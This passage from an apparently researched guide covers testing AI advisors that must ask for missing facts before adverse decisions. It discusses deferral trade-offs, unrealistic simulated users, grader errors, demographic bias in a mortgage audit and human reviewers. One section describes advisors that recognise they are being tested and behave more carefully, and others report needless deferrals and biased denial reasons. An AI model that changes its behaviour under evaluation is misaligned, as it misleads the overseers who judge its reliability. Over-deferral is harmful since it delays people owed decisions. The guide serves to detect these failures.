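GPT-5.3-Codex asked too few questions, averaging one per database task although each task had about four gaps. Gemini averaged 6.6, but fewer than half were relevant. Elfeki and colleagues score questions with a version of F1, which penalises irrelevant questions as well as missed gaps, so a model that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions gets only about 0.15. The tested models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

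A developer can test an advisor in the same way by giving it a folder instead of a summary. The clerk's folder might hold the rota, the attendance log, the leave record and a long absence policy, with a rule on page nine that lets supervisors approve leave by word of mouth. An advisor that stops at the blank leave record will miss this rule and think the blank proves that the clerk's leave was not approved.

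Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking questions and at least one model could usually succeed when given all the answers. The first condition needs to change for adverse actions, because an advisor choosing between two verdicts can guess right half the time. Running each case once with each possible answer, and requiring the right verdict both times, solves this. The simulated colleague is also unrealistically helpful, because it tells the advisor when it has asked about the wrong thing, which a real manager seldom does.

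### Why the share of incomplete files matters

Suppose Model A defers on 90% of incomplete files and 40% of complete ones, while Model B defers on 70% and 10%. If 20% of an organisation's real files are incomplete, 1,000 files would produce these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct deferrals | 180 | 140 |
| Needless deferrals | 320 | 80 |
| Premature verdicts | 20 | 60 |
| Share of deferrals that are needless | 64% | 36% |

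Model A gives premature verdicts in 2% of all files, and Model B in 6%. But nearly two-thirds of the people delayed by Model A's questions are delayed unnecessarily, and staff who notice this may start to ignore the questions.

Choosing A over B prevents 40 premature verdicts and adds 240 needless deferrals. A is therefore better only if a premature verdict does more than six times as much harm as a needless deferral.

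The clerk's case gives a rough estimate of that ratio, assuming all the incomplete files are like hers. Searching for a leave record was worth 16.8 units before counting the wait, and each day of waiting added a loss of 2. If a deferral takes one day, a premature verdict gives up a net benefit of 14.8 and a needless deferral loses 2. The ratio is 7.4, so A is better. If a deferral takes two days, the figures are 12.8 and 4, the ratio falls to 3.2, and B is better. A more inquisitive advisor therefore suits an organisation that answers questions faster.

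The break-even ratio also depends on the share of files that are incomplete. It drops to 1.5 if half are incomplete and rises to 28.5 if only 5% are. An organisation can estimate this share by having specialists investigate a random sample of past files, including ones that nobody complained about. It should do this separately for each kind of decision, since it might reasonably choose A for dismissals and B for written warnings.

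### Unrealistic simulated people

Having real managers and clerks answer every test question would be slow, so developers simulate them. The simulated people tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with 31 simulators. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Many simulators volunteered details that people left out and complained less when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

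In a small trial, instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The model used to simulate the user can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user changed the same agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points, which is enough to reverse a close comparison between two advisors.

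Checks on simulator quality can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced ten faults, such as revealing every requirement at the start, approving broken work or favouring one agent. Of four existing sets of checks, two detected six faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed the favouritism. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers had also chosen the faults.

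A developer can borrow the idea by creating a faulty simulated manager who mentions the supervisor's approval before the advisor asks. If the quality check rates this manager as highly as the normal one, it cannot detect a simulator that makes the test too easy. The simulated people should also include a hesitant clerk and an evasive supervisor, since Zhang, Shi and colleagues warn that tests with only cooperative, informative clients overestimate a model's ability.

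Some of the test still needs real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest having them complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the models' ranking stays the same.

### Mistakes by model graders

Developers often use another model to decide whether the advisor identified the right missing information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) distinguishes false-lenient grading, which passes a reply that should fail, from false-strict grading, which fails a reply that should pass. The study withheld the second half of a user's last message and compared the graders' judgements with those of a human panel on 50 replies. The models' apparent safety depended on who the human raters were and whether the grader came from the same provider as the model being graded.

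In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash pointed out that the message was cut off but answered anyway. A grader that checks only whether a reply mentions missing information would pass this one, so the grader must also check whether the model withheld its verdict.

Even a fairly good grader makes the difference between advisors look smaller than it is. Suppose it gives credit to 90% of the replies that name the right gap and 10% of those that don't. An advisor that names the gap on 80% of files will score 74%, and one that names it on 20% will score 26%. A developer can measure the grader's error rates by having specialists grade a few hundred of the same replies. Elfeki et al. checked their simulated colleague this way and found that it recognised 91% of the relevant questions, and that 97% of those it accepted were relevant.

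The developer should also report replies that the grader could not score. Chen and colleagues leave out cases where the grader's output is unreadable. If rambling replies cause more of these failures, leaving them out will make models that ramble look better than they are.

### Advisors that recognise a test

An advisor that can tell it is being tested may take more care than it would with a real manager. Artificial gaps in a task are an obvious clue. Elfeki and colleagues banned placeholders such as "TODO" and required every task to read like a genuine request, but editing can't guarantee that a model won't notice that it is being tested.

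Before release, developers can check whether test results hold for real files by running the advisor on real files while staff decide as usual without seeing its advice. Specialists then identify the incomplete files and compare how often the advisor defers on them with how often it defers on test files whose gaps are about as hard to spot. If it defers on 90% of the incomplete test files but only 60% of the similar real ones, the test score overstates how often it defers when real files are incomplete.

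The developer can also give the advisor the same file twice, described once as an exercise and once as a live case. The advisor should respond the same way both times. Different responses would show that such cues affect it, but matching responses would not rule out that it can recognise a test in other ways.

### Differences between groups

An advisor could have good average scores and still ask more of some people than others. To check for this, the developer can change only a name or neighbourhood and compare the results. *Hidden in the Reasons*, the November 2026 mortgage audit, shows how to do this with real cases.

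The researchers took US mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each by replacing the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share with those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income in the same metropolitan area. They left the applicant's own finances unchanged. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small open models.

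The decisions were compared using McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the two versions get different results. Suppose an advisor assesses 1,000 pairs and treats both versions alike in 920. In the other 80, it defers only for the first group 55 times and only for the second group 25 times. If the group made no difference, the split should be close to 40–40, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests. The overall deferral rates might be 35.5% and 32.5%, a difference that looks much less alarming.

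Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often than the matched white-neighbourhood versions. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 34.0% of the matched white-neighbourhood versions.

The reasons for denial are more relevant to deferral. Among applications from Black neighbourhoods in Illinois that Qwen2.5-7B denied in both versions, it gave "incomplete application" as a reason for 78.1% of the minority versions and 66.7% of the white ones. Mistral-7B, whose denial rates hardly differed, cited unverifiable information for 29.0% of the versions from Asian neighbourhoods in New York and 14.0% of the corresponding white versions. Both versions contained exactly the same information about the applicant, and an audit of approvals alone would have missed the difference in reasons.

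Instructions to be fair did not work reliably. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's average denial gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6.

The applications had no credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers used a prompt format that the models had not been trained on, and larger models may behave differently. The method itself would work for any advisor.

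The developer should compare how often the advisor defers for each group, treating complete and incomplete files separately. Members of a group wait for no reason if the advisor defers more often on their complete files, and they face more premature verdicts if it defers less often on their incomplete ones. If it does both, the two differences could cancel out in the overall rate. The developer should also compare which facts the advisor requests for each group. The tests should use several names for each group, because a single name may also suggest an age or social class.

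The audit used settings that made each model give the same reply every time. If an advisor's replies vary, the developer should first run the same files twice to see how often the result changes by chance.

### Whether reviewers check a flagged gap

An advisor that correctly identifies a missing fact helps only if the reviewer then finds it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that a model's score can anchor reviewers' judgment, and that human oversight means little unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

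The available evidence comes from a very different task, checking AI-generated product advertisements. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers did this with the help of AI graders. They accepted 75% of the graders' findings that a product looked wrong, although only 46% of such findings matched the labels of people who had not seen them. One reviewer had marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden, but marked 59% when they were visible, close to the others' 64%.

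This suggests that reviewers often follow a flag, but they didn't follow the graders blindly. They found most of the problems in the scripts themselves. Some of the extra product findings they accepted may have been real faults that people overlook without help.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment that is closer to adverse actions. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who did not respond to a claim. Each participant reviewed 12 cases and decided whether the claim met every legal requirement. Only some participants saw an AI assistant's recommendations and citations. If anyone ran out of time, the software marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied. An employer should instead mark unfinished checks as not satisfied, because nobody has confirmed them.

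Participants in both studies judged the material in front of them. Neither design measures whether a reviewer would pick up the phone and ask the clerk's supervisor about leave, so an organisation has to test that itself. The hiring review suggests comparing four arrangements:

- people working alone
- people who see only the model's prediction
- people who also see the evidence for it
- people using a system that can defer or request information

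For an advisor, the most useful result is how often the reviewer obtains the missing fact before deciding. The organisation should include some test files where the advisor flags a gap that doesn't exist and some where it misses a real one, because a reviewer who accepts every flag will order needless inquiries and one who looks only at flagged items will approve premature verdicts. The organisation should also record how long each review takes and whether reviewers follow the advisor more often for some groups than others.

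### What to track after release

Once the advisor is in use, three records can reveal problems that the tests missed:

| Record | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Decisions changed on appeal or review, and the fact that changed each one | People who give up do not appear |
| Waiting times | People still waiting after 7, 14 and 30 days, including those with open cases | An average of closed cases leaves out the longest waits |
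| Unanswered requests | Requests without a reply, by recipient and channel, and whether they arrived | The number also falls if the advisor stops asking |

Suppose an employer reverses ten dismissals in a year. If only one in five wrongly dismissed people appeals and wins, about 50 people were wrongly dismissed. The employer can check this by investigating a random sample of decisions each month, including cases in which the advisor asked nothing and nobody appealed. The sample also gives a current estimate of how many files are incomplete. If that number has changed, a different model may now be the better choice.

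In the child benefit case, the agency closed the easy cases first, so its early results were not representative of all its cases. Grouping cases by the month they opened and following each group until nearly all have closed avoids this bias.

If more requests go unanswered, the organisation should examine the requests themselves. If clerks reply to texts but not to messages in the staff portal, it should send the requests by text. If managers often abandon the conversation at the advisor's third question, that question may be unnecessary, or the managers may be going ahead without advice. The organisation can find out by checking what they did next.

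The organisation should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or its own rules. It should decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the advisor for a given kind of decision, because that is harder to decide fairly once managers depend on the advisor. Each time a decision is reversed, the organisation can also create a new test family in which the missing fact is the one that changed the decision.
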